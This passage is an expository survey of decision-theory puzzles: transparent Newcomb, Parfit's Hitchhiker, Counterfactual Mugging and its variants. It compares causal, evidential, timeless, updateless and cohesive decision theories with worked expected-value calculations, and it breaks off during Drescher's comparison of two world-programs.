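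Greene cites a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that forbids this pattern of choice. Under this principle, if you can tell that you would prefer one option whatever you learned, you should choose it without waiting for the information. Greene notes that if the principle applies only when the agent's choice does not causally affect the state of the world, it requires only that a theory give the same advice whether or not the agent can see into box B. CDT satisfies it by recommending two-boxing in both cases, and a theory that recommends one-boxing in both would satisfy it too.

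On one argument, even a causal decision theorist might leave the $1,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues that a perfect predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a copy of you, and that you cannot know whether you are the original or the copy. He was discussing opaque boxes, but under Drescher's rule the simulated agent sees the million too. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real box. A causal decision theorist who cares about the real agent's winnings should therefore one-box if she thinks her chance of being the simulation is more than about 1 in 1,000.

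This argument depends on how the predictor works. A predictor may not need to simulate the agent, just as an engineer can work out what a calculator would show without building a second one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time might just be a good judge of character. If the agent knows that the predictor used no simulation of this kind, CDT recommends taking both boxes, as before.

### The same problem as the Hitchhiker

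The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker plays the part of the predictor. Her question, whether the traveller would pay once he was in town, corresponds to the question in Drescher's rule, whether the agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw the million. With the usual figures, the outcomes match as well:

| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent Newcomb problem | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches town and pays | −$1,000 | Sees a full box and one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
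| Reaches town and keeps the money | $0 | Sees a full box and two-boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees an empty box and two-boxes | $1,000 |

Each outcome in transparent Newcomb is worth exactly $1,001,000 more than its counterpart in Parfit's hitchhiker. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which act has the highest expected value, so CDT and EDT must each treat the two problems alike. According to Arbital, no known decision theory treats them differently.

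The match with Parfit's Hitchhiker is not quite complete, because an agent who sees an empty box can still leave the $1,000 behind, while the traveller has no corresponding choice in the desert. This doesn't affect whether the box is full under Drescher's rule, because the predictor simulates only the agent's response to a full box. If it simulated the response to an empty box instead, the comparison would fail. For the cases to match, the driver would have to predict whether the traveller would pay $1,000 while still stranded.

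Even so, some people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a sense of debt explains this, which a change to the story would test. Suppose the driver has no use for money and gives lifts only to people who will burn $1,000 when they reach town. Nobody loses money if the traveller keeps his, but the outcomes for him are the same as before. Anyone who would pay the original driver but would not burn the money is probably moved by a sense of debt, which would not influence the selfish agent in the puzzle.

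Other people may be moved by the promise. The traveller has told the driver that he will pay, whereas the agent with the boxes may never have heard of the predictor until she saw the million. Drescher doubts that an earlier resolution makes the difference. He argues that unless the resolution physically prevents her from choosing otherwise, she still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes, and he sees no good explanation of why that reason should depend on whether she resolved anything beforehand. He also considers a predictor that examined the state of the world before the agent was born, and he thinks that someone who one-boxes can expect a better outcome even then.

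The stakes also feel different, even though the traveller is already safe from dying in the desert when he has to choose, just as the agent is in no danger of losing the million in front of her. Refusing to pay brings to mind a man dying of thirst, while a two-boxer goes home with $1,000 at worst.

Someone who is sure that she should pay the driver may conclude from the comparison that she should also leave the $1,000 in the box, while someone who is sure about taking both boxes may conclude that a purely selfish traveller should keep his money. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people "insane" for thinking it rational to one-box when they can see that the box is full, and on the usual figures the same verdict would apply to a selfish traveller who paid. A person who would burn $1,000 in town and still take both boxes is in a more awkward position, because she cannot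 appeal to a debt and neither CDT nor EDT gives her any other reason to treat the cases differently.

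## Counterfactual Mugging and the arguments for and against paying

An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem still gets the million, but in Drescher's case with two simulations she may get nothing. As Yudkowsky describes the case in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the predictor fills box B only if it predicts that she would one-box whether the box looked full or empty, and it errs 1% of the time. An agent who would one-box either way can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who would one-box when box B is full but take the $1,000 when it is empty can expect only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.

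An agent who would one-box whether box B is full or empty will find it empty one time in a hundred. She can work out that the predictor has made a mistake. Drescher argues that she should still leave the $1,000, even though doing so will not put the million in box B.

Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley, thought of a simpler case, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. Every day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. She can give the beggar a penny. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a beggar a penny if she had met one instead. Von Korff proposed that an agent should plan all her future decisions to maximise her expected utility now, and then stick to the plan. A traveller who does this gives the beggar a penny, even if she cares only about herself. Easwaran thought this a very odd way to behave,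 though he accepted that it seemed to be the best overall plan.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, published on LessWrong in March 2009, introduced the problem's name and its usual form, with a request for $100 on tails and a prize of $10,000 on heads. Nesov specified that the agent hears about the deal only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

Nesov's version is simpler because, as Drescher pointed out, it needs one simulation where his own case used two. Omega also tells the agent how the coin landed, whereas Drescher's agent has to deduce the result. In both cases, the agent gives up a small sum because she would have received a larger one if a random event had gone differently. Both writers thought she should decide using the event's original probabilities.

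Nesov's condition that the deal is unique also removes an easy reason to pay, which is the prospect of future deals. Von Korff's traveller is on the road every day, and Von Korff pointed out that if people could get food only from such gods, generosity would soon spread. If Omega came back regularly and judged people by their records, even a causal decision theorist might pay. If she expects one more meeting, being taken for a payer then would give her a one-half chance of $10,000, so paying $100 today is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Omega will take her for one by more than two percentage points.

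### What a policy of paying is worth

If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying has an expected value before the toss of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

To allow for a fallible predictor and a biased coin, let h be the chance of heads, p Omega's accuracy, R the prize and C the payment. Suppose that Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers. On heads, a payer receives the prize with probability p and a refuser with probability 1 − p, because Omega will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. The expected values are:

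- Paying: hpR − (1 − h)C
- Refusing: h(1 − p)R

Paying is therefore the better policy when

h(2p − 1)R > (1 − h)C.

With a fair coin and Nesov's figures, this becomes (2p − 1) × $10,000 > $100, so paying is the better policy only if Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.5%. Yudkowsky's version has a payment of $1,000 and a prize of $1,000,000, which lowers the threshold to 50.05%. If the prize were only $150 for a $100 payment, the threshold would rise to 83.3%. The coin's odds matter less, since with a perfect predictor and Nesov's figures, paying is the better policy whenever the chance of heads is above 1 in 101.

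The calculation also assumes that Omega is honest. One of Nesov's readers posted a comment under the name of Omega, saying that the coin had landed tails and asking everyone for $100. Another sensibly replied, "I don't believe you." If 99 out of 100 people who tell this story are swindlers who always ask for money and never give any, a policy of paying loses an average of $49.50 per encounter.

### Why both standard theories refuse

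When the agent chooses, she knows that the coin landed tails. A causal decision theorist sees that paying will make her $100 poorer and have no other effect, so she refuses.

An evidential decision theorist would treat paying as evidence that Omega would have given her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But she has updated on tails and now gives heads a probability of zero, so the prize adds nothing to the expected value of paying. She compares −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing, and refuses too.

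Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory runs into the same difficulty. In July 2009 he wrote that "Yes" was the only reflectively consistent answer to Omega, the only one that an agent would not want to change in herself if she expected many such problems. He admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but he could not formalize this within his theory. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which recommends paying, appeared a few weeks later.

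### The commitment she would have made

Anyone who understood the deal before the toss would want to commit to paying. Nesov suggested a contract with a third party, under which the agent would lose $1,000 if she refused to pay Omega. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that someone who can precommit should do so. But Nesov's agent never had the chance, and it is not obvious why she should be bound by a commitment she would have made but did not.

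One of Nesov's readers asked people to imagine that the coin had landed the other way. Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it found that you would have refused to pay $100. You would certainly wish you had been the sort of person who pays. The reader added that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, then when Y happens "you'd better bloody well do X". Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, so heads and tails are no longer equally likely, and being the sort of person who pays now just loses you $100.

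The argument works better in Newcomb's original problem. An agent who takes one box, even if she never promised to, learns that she was a one-boxer all along and that the million is almost certainly there. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who decides to pay after tails learns that she was a payer all along, but this tells her only that she is about to lose $100.

A third reader tried to make paying look ordinary. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out when the company's van arrives, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Most of those who replied thought you should pay him, but they also noticed differences from Counterfactual Mugging. You will go on living next door to Bob, and you want him to do you similar favours. Nothing in the story suggests that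 he would have kept the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket. Bob has also spent his own money on your behalf, which makes him more like the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker than like Omega.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a March 2024 essay mainly about how to draw conclusions from one's own existence, gives a fuller defence of refusing. It argues that an evidential decision theorist should take the best act available to her, and that committing to a policy is sometimes one of the available acts. She should therefore commit to paying if she can do so before the toss, but refuse if she is "born into" the problem with the coin already on the ground. According to the essay, this is consistent because she has different options at the two times. The essay also argues that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", and that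 there is no reason to decide as if it might.

In the comments, a critic pointed out that agents who foresee such problems will change themselves so that they no longer update, and their successors will inherit the change. Eventually hardly anyone will decide as the essay recommends, which would be strange if the essay were correct. The author replied that those agents will have been bound by their predecessors, but no predecessor bound him. The critic then asked him to suppose that he resolves today to be bound by the probabilities he now holds. He could equally reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the problem, and that his failure to do so was a historical accident he can still correct. The author saw nothing to correct. He said it would be a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor who had to choose between plans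 before knowing who he was, and that this was not his own point of view. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that sort of power over them.

A defender of paying can reply that people settle on ways of making decisions before they meet most of the problems they will face. Before you meet Omega, a way of deciding that would lead you to pay is worth more than one that would not. This gives someone who has not yet met Omega a good reason to become a payer. It is much less persuasive to someone who first hears about the deal from Omega, and Nesov designed the problem around that person.

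### The chance of being Omega's simulation

Aaronson's argument about Newcomb's problem, that the agent may herself be the predictor's simulation, applies here too. Suppose that on heads Omega runs a detailed simulation in which the agent hears that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" might then be the simulation, in which case her paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. Let s be her probability that she is the simulation. If she cares about the real agent's winnings, and simulated payments cost the real agent nothing, she should pay when

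s × $10,000 > (1 − s) × $100,

which means that s must be greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. If Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails, 50% is a natural estimate for s. Even a causal decision theorist should then pay.

As before, the argument depends on how Omega makes its prediction and on whether the agent cares about someone else's bank balance. It is also hard to reconcile with Omega's honesty. If the coin landed heads and a simulated Omega announces tails, the announcement is false. An Omega that was honest even towards simulated agents could not make that announcement, so an agent who heard "tails" could conclude that she was real.

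One could instead assume that Omega is honest only with real people. Then the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, because she doesn't know whether she is a real person. Such doubts may well be reasonable, and they would justify paying. But the theories disagree about the agent who is certain the coin landed tails, and she has no such justification.

### A version in which payers always come out ahead

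In Nesov's problem, an agent who refuses after tails is $100 richer than one who pays. Chris Leong and another LessWrong contributor, Cousin_it, independently suggested a variant in which this is no longer so, called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks her for $100 in either case. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The results with a perfect predictor are:

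| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing. But once the coin has landed, refusing leaves the agent $100 better off, holding fixed what she would have done if it had landed the other way. A causal decision theorist therefore refuses either way and gets nothing. The name comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the other player is the agent as she would have been if the coin had landed differently.

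LessWrong's entry presents this as a reason to consider counterfactual possibilities as well as the branch one is in, and it holds that an agent who updates will get nothing. But an agent who updates can still profit if she follows EDT. Suppose she sees heads. Paying is evidence that she would also have paid on tails, since she would have reasoned in much the same way, and the $10,000 that depends on Omega's prediction is in the actual world. She should therefore pay if doing so raises the probability that she would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point. She can collect her $9,900 without caring about any world except her own, and can then consistently refuse in Nesov's original problem, where there is no prize to collect after tails.

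One suggested repair is to have Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The agent's reasons would then differ slightly between the two cases, so she could not assume she would choose the same way in both. Still, for an evidential decision theorist facing the $200 request, a link of only two percentage points between her choices in the two cases would make paying worthwhile.

The variant is a serious objection to anyone who ignores what she would have done in situations that she knows did not arise, because her actual winnings depend on those hypothetical choices. An argument from the variant to paying in the original problem would also have to show that she should care about winnings that nobody receives.

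### Paying for a benefit that nobody receives

Nesov himself asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could be "an example of winning". Many LessWrong contributors had argued for one-boxing on the grounds that rational agents should win, but in his problem, agents who refuse to pay after tails end up with more money than those who pay.

An insurer could charge nothing in advance and instead ask for $100 at the end of the year from every household whose house is still standing. It would give $10,000 to a household whose house had burned down if it predicted that the household would have paid had the house survived. If more than one house in 101 burns down each year and the predictions are perfect, households willing to pay gain money on average. A householder whose house survives the year gains nothing by paying her $100, but most people would probably tell her to pay.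 They may be thinking of her neighbours, whose claims the insurer has to fund, or of her cover for next year. Neither consideration applies to an agent who meets Omega, because Omega doesn't need the money and won't return.

Drescher and Nesov both recognised that paying is easier to justify with a quantum coin, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this interpretation, both results occur in different branches of reality, so an agent who pays on tails has a counterpart in another branch who really does have $10,000. Nesov ruled out this justification by supposing that the coin lands tails in almost every branch. An agent who would pay only if the coin were quantum is motivated by concern for people in other branches, and so has no reason to pay Nesov's Omega.

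Omega itself may make paying look foolish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging, but in which nobody demands money because of a coin flip. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who knows how she would behave with either card. Bob then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars.

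If Alice has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or $0.50 a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability that it is high is always 50%, and she loses $0.25 every game. So she does better with a policy of hiding low cards, even though hiding one costs her $0.25 and the policy only helps her when she draws a high card. Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, preferred it to Nesov's story because Omega seems to be playing a trick on the agent, whereas Alice creates the situation herself by trying to keep a secret.

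Hiding a low card seems more sensible than paying Omega. People who refuse to discuss their health even when they have nothing to hide do something similar, though they usually expect more questions in future. If Alice will play only once, and Bob has already made up his mind about what she would do with each card, then she is in exactly the same position as Nesov's agent. Someone who would show the card in those circumstances should also refuse to pay Omega.

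Others may be unsure whether paying is right, and this uncertainty could be a reason to pay. If the case for paying is sound, paying is worth an expected $4,950 by the prior probabilities. If it is not, paying wastes $100. When these amounts are weighted by a person's confidence in the case for paying, the threshold for paying is slightly less than 2% confidence. This may be prudent advice for someone who actually meets Omega, but it does not show which view is correct. It also makes the answer depend heavily on the size of the prize. With a prize of $10 million, a person would have to pay even if she thought the case for paying had only one chance in 40,000 of being sound.

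### No-mega and the choice of prior

A comment on Nesov's post introduced another predictor, No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega doesn't ask you to do anything. It describes Counterfactual Mugging to you and predicts whether you would have paid Omega if it had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused, and nothing if you would have paid.

Suppose that an agent will meet No-mega with probability q, and otherwise Omega. With perfect predictors, her two policies have these expected values:

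- Paying Omega: (1 − q) × $4,950
- Refusing Omega: q × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if q is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. So refusing is better if No-mega is at least half as likely as Omega. One reader did the same calculation with a payment of $1,000 and found a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31. He concluded that the usual explanations of why an updateless agent pays are incomplete.

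An agent who pays Omega can hardly dismiss No-mega because she met Omega instead. She pays because she still gives weight to the possibility of heads, although she knows that the coin landed tails. Her answer to Omega helps to determine what she would have received from No-mega, just as it helps to determine what she would have received on heads. An agent who updates can dismiss No-mega once she meets Omega, but she refuses to pay Omega anyway.

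No-mega is also hard to dismiss as a cheat, because it responds only to what people would do when Omega asks for $100, and Omega awards its own prize on the same basis. By contrast, someone could always invent a being that punishes people for following a particular decision theory itself. One reader proposed a predictor that kills the families of everyone except "Alphabetic" decision theorists.

A better reply is to introduce another predictor, which gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. If an agent thinks she is as likely to meet this predictor as to meet No-mega, the two cancel out and paying is again the better policy. She might well think so if she knows nothing about either. But her reason for paying now includes a judgement about how common each kind of predictor is, which Nesov's calculation did not require.

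Nesov's figure of $4,950 comes from setting aside how the coin landed and keeping everything else the agent knows, including that she has met Omega. If she also sets aside having met Omega, whether she should pay depends on q, and if she sets aside nothing, she refuses. The probabilities that clearly favour paying are those of someone who knows about Omega's deal but not the result of the toss. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because she learned about both at the same moment.

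## Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends one-boxing and paying the driver, as he designed it to, but it gives an agent no reason to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. In 2009 Wei Dai and the philosopher Christopher Meacham each worked out a theory that gives her a reason to pay. In both theories, the agent follows the plan that is best according to the probabilities she had before her observations.

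### Where timeless decision theory stops

According to Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation that her reasoning carries out. More than one object can carry out the same computation. In the discussion of Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Yudkowsky gave the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, working on the same sum. Someone who doesn't know the answer should still expect the displays to agree, although neither calculator affects the other. Likewise, an agent and an accurate model of her carry out the same computation. When she supposes that she one-boxes, she should also suppose that the predictor's model one-boxes, and therefore that the million is there.

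TDT can handle cases in which the agent has already seen the million. Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that an observation that depends on the agent's choice does not stay fixed when she supposes a different choice. Whether box B is full depends on what the predictor's model did, so an agent who supposes that she takes both boxes should suppose that she would have found box B empty. Likewise, a hitchhiker who supposes that she keeps the driver's money should suppose that she is still in the desert.

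The coin in Counterfactual Mugging is different because the agent's decision doesn't affect how it lands. Once she has heard "tails", she treats the coin as tails whether she supposes that she pays or that she refuses. She can accept that Omega's model runs the same computation as she does, so that it pays if she pays. But Omega gives no prize after tails, whatever its model did, so TDT recommends refusing, as CDT and EDT do.

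TDT therefore already gives the agent all the influence she needs over Omega's prediction, but it assigns no weight to the one possibility in which that prediction would have earned her anything.

### Dai's algorithm

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) restored that weight by leaving out the agent's updating step. TDT was still unpublished, and Dai wrote that he was combining ideas from the forum because he had little hope of seeing TDT soon. His theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

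Dai described choice from the position of a computer program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and everything it perceives, and must return an output. It also has a list of world-programs, each of which describes a whole possible world, including any place in that world where S runs. In the simplest case, the algorithm works like this:

1. Take one possible output and suppose that S returns it on input X.
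2. Work out how each world-program would then run. This includes world-programs that never run S itself but do run other code that always gives the same answers.
3. Multiply the value of each result by the prior probability of its world-program, and add up the products.
4. Repeat this for every other possible output, and return the output with the highest total.

In the general version, what happens in one world can affect how much the agent cares about another. Let E₁, E₂, … be the histories of the world-programs, U the value of a combination of histories, and P_Y the probability of that combination if S returns Y. The algorithm returns the Y that maximises

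Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …).

Even someone who has a program's full code may be unable to work out everything it will do, so the formula contains probabilities. Dai left estimating them to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and admitted that handling such uncertainty was an open problem.

For Counterfactual Mugging he wrote a short world-program that runs once for each result of the coin. (He had the agent pay on heads. The version here follows Nesov.) The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S returns "pay". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". With a perfect predictor, the agent's final balances are:

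| S returns on "tails" | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference between the averages is $4,950, which is the value of a policy of paying. An agent who has just heard "tails" does this calculation and hands over the money. She knows from her observation which input she is responding to, but she still uses the prior to work out what each response is worth. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) makes the same point, that her decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and that learning she is in the tails world does not change the weight of either.

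An agent who never updates can still handle everyday tasks, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella, and Dai's second example shows why. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and she scores better the more accurate her probabilities are. Suppose the first two balls are red. Her response to "red, red" affects her score only in orderings that begin with two reds. The third ball is red in three-eighths of those orderings, so her best answer is 3/8, the same answer an updating agent would give.

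The agent can ignore the other orders because nothing in them depends on what she would say after two reds. In Counterfactual Mugging, however, Omega's prediction in the heads world depends on what she would say after tails. UDT and ordinary updating therefore give different advice only when something in a possibility that the agent's observations have ruled out depends on her response to those observations.

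### Two copies that must answer differently

Dai's first version chooses an output only for the input that the agent has received. This causes trouble when the best response to one input depends on the response to another. Suppose someone copies an agent, then shows the number 1 to one copy and 2 to the other. Each must choose A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if they choose differently, and nothing if they choose alike.

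Whether the copy that sees 1 should choose A depends on what S returns on input 2, and the copy that sees 2 has the same problem with input 1. Neither copy has a reason to prefer A to B. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

In February 2010 Dai published a repair for what he called a bug. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the repaired algorithm, which does its main calculation before it looks at the input. It considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy, and works out

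EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E is one way all the world-programs might run, and M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if S follows f. The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X), the output that f* assigns to the actual input X.

There are four policies for the two copies. Choosing A on both numbers or B on both earns nothing. Choosing A on 1 and B on 2 earns $20 in total, as does choosing B on 1 and A on 2. The algorithm can select either of these two, because both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. One copy then looks up the response to 1 and the other looks up the response to 2.

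Dai had come close to this idea in the comments on his 2009 post. He imagined a program that returns whatever its creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for that input in a giant table of responses. But the entries depend on how the creator makes decisions. A creator who follows CDT will enter "pay" if Omega has not yet made its prediction, because the entry will influence the prediction, and "refuse" if Omega has already made it. Another contributor objected that a human creator was "running BRAINS, not a decision theory". The repaired algorithm avoids the problem because it fills in the table itself, using its own prior.

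Comparing whole policies can take a lot of computation. With two acts and 20 possible observations, there are already 1,048,576 policies. *Embedded Agency* raises a more basic difficulty, which faster computers would not remove. An agent can select the best policy in advance only if her prior covers every situation she might meet, and real agents sometimes think of possibilities that had never occurred to them before.

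### The visible million as a choice of policy

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see either a full box B or an empty one, so she too has four policies. Suppose that the predictor follows Drescher's rule and fills box B only if it predicts that she would one-box on seeing the million. If its predictions are 99% accurate, the policies are worth:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Calculation | Expected value |
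|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when box B contains the million and take it when box B is empty. The predictor ignores what the agent would do if she saw an empty box, so one-boxing in that case gains her nothing. Always one-boxing is worth $10 less because she loses $1,000 whenever the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

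One-boxing when the box is full raises the value of the agent's policy by at least $979,010, whatever she would do if it were empty. Taking both boxes when the box is empty is also better, whatever she would do if it were full. Because the better choice in each case doesn't depend on her choice in the other, Dai's first version handles this problem as well as the repaired version.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If an agent takes the $1,000 when the box is empty, one-boxing when it is full is the better policy as long as the predictor is more than 50.03% accurate, the same threshold as for the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

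### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a similar theory through a puzzle that has no predictor. A draft existed by 20 May 2009, before Dai's post appeared, and the published version cites none of the discussion on LessWrong.

In a puzzle by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he gets through them all in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to Eve, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and taking infinitely many. If Eve follows either CDT or EDT, she therefore takes each piece as it is offered and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 units.

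Arntzenius and his colleagues argued that this is not a defect in the standard theories, since Eve meets disaster only because she cannot bind herself in advance to stop. Meacham replied that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Her success in that problem does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one, at least if some other theory would have saved her. The same reply can be made to a causal decision theorist who refuses to pay Omega but points out that, before the toss, she would gladly have signed a contract to pay.

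Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to choose the act to which she would have wanted to bind herself. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face. (A decision problem here includes her beliefs and utilities at the time, so a strategy can take account of what she has learned.) The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

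CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially assigns to w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows CS. In the evidential version of the theory, this is an ordinary conditional probability. In the causal version, it reflects only what her following CS would bring about.

Meacham did not discuss Counterfactual Mugging, but the evidential version recommends paying as long as the agent's initial beliefs give heads and tails equal probability. The agent need not have made a plan or a promise, or even have thought about Omega before.

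The causal version and UDT give different recommendations for some predictors. Meacham considers one that makes its prediction before the agent is born, so none of her strategies can affect the prediction. The causal version recommends taking both boxes, while UDT recommends one-boxing however early the prediction comes, because the output of S makes the same difference to the world-program whenever the predictor examines S.

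The evidential version has its own difficulty if the agent is born knowing what is in the boxes. Her initial beliefs already specify the contents, so her strategy gives no further evidence about them, and this version recommends taking both boxes. Meacham preferred to read "initial beliefs" as the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence at all, which removes the difficulty but leaves open what those beliefs should be.

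Several people had asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. He answered that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" just means "what standard decision theory recommends". He defended cohesive decision theory on the grounds that it gives intuitively correct advice. This defence is persuasive in Eve's case, because almost nobody would advise her to get herself expelled from Eden by eating, but much less persuasive in Omega's, because the dispute there is over people's intuitions about paying.

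Meacham listed one-boxing in front of a visible million as one of the theory's counterintuitive consequences, although Drescher and Dai regarded it as the right answer. Another involves an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory tells her to go, even though she will probably drink. Dai's theory avoids this problem only because he wrote it for a program that always does what it calculates to be best. A person choosing a policy must also consider whether she will stick to it.

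### A card game without Omega

Eve's apple involves no predictor, but the apple has infinitely many pieces. *Embedded Agency* describes a card game that needs only an opponent who reasons well. Alice loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives that her card is high. Bob is in the next room and can't see her face, but he understands how she thinks. He loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he minimizes his expected loss by reporting the probability he actually believes.

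Alice's four policies cost her the following amounts:

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only high cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show the card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Alice cannot do better by showing low cards only some of the time. If she hides every high card and shows low ones with probability r, Bob will think a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − r), and her average loss will be 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars. This loss rises from $0.25 if she never shows a low card to $0.33 if she shows half of them and $0.50 if she shows them all.

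No policy beats hiding every card. If Bob reasons correctly, his probability for a high card will average ½ over many games, whatever Alice does. Her average loss is the average of the square of that probability, which equals ¼ plus its variance. Any information she gives Bob moves his probability away from ½ in some games, which increases the variance.

An Alice who updates can't take advantage of this, because she shows every low card and Bob knows that she does.

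If Bob wrongly believed that Alice always hid her card, she could do better still by showing the low ones and hiding the high ones, losing only $0.125 a game on average. But suppose he sees through her with probability d, and otherwise assumes that she hides everything. Showing only low cards then costs her 0.125 + 0.375d dollars on average. This is more than the $0.25 she loses by always hiding if d is greater than 1/3, so Bob does not have to be very perceptive for always hiding to be the better policy.

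### Whether the world-program assumes its answer

UDT needs a world-program before it can recommend anything, and Drescher worried that whoever writes the program has already decided what the agent should do. His objection came from a bug he had found in TDT.

In Drescher's example, the predictor fills box B if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would one-box on seeing the million, or a certain distant digit of pi is zero. The agent can't calculate the digit and gives zero a probability of 10%, but she very much wants it to be zero. She sees that the box is full. If she supposes that she takes both boxes, she can infer that the digit is zero, since otherwise the box would be empty. Drescher argued that TDT, as Yudkowsky had defined it, would treat the digit as depending on her choice and would tell her to take both boxes, even though her choice can't change the digit.

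Dai showed in the same thread that UDT avoids this mistake. In his world-program, a digit of zero is worth $1 billion to the agent, and she takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. Her two options at a full box are worth:

- One-boxing: 0.1 × $1,000,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,100
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,101,000

The hoped-for billion adds $100 million to both totals, so it does not affect the comparison. One-boxing is better by $799,100. The agent makes no false inference about pi, because she does not use the fact that the box is full when she compares the options.

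Drescher called this "very elegant", but he noticed that S appears twice in Dai's program. It makes the agent's choice, and it is also the code that the predictor examines. He proposed a rival program in which the predictor examines S1, a separate piece of code that in fact gives the same answers as S. Applied to the ordinary transparent problem, the two programs have these consequences:

| | Predictor examines S | Predictor examines S1 |
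|---|---|---|
| If S one-boxed at a full box | Box B would be full | Box B would be as it is |
| If S two-boxed at a full box | Box B would be empty | Box B would be as it is |
| Better choice at a full box | One-box | Two-box |

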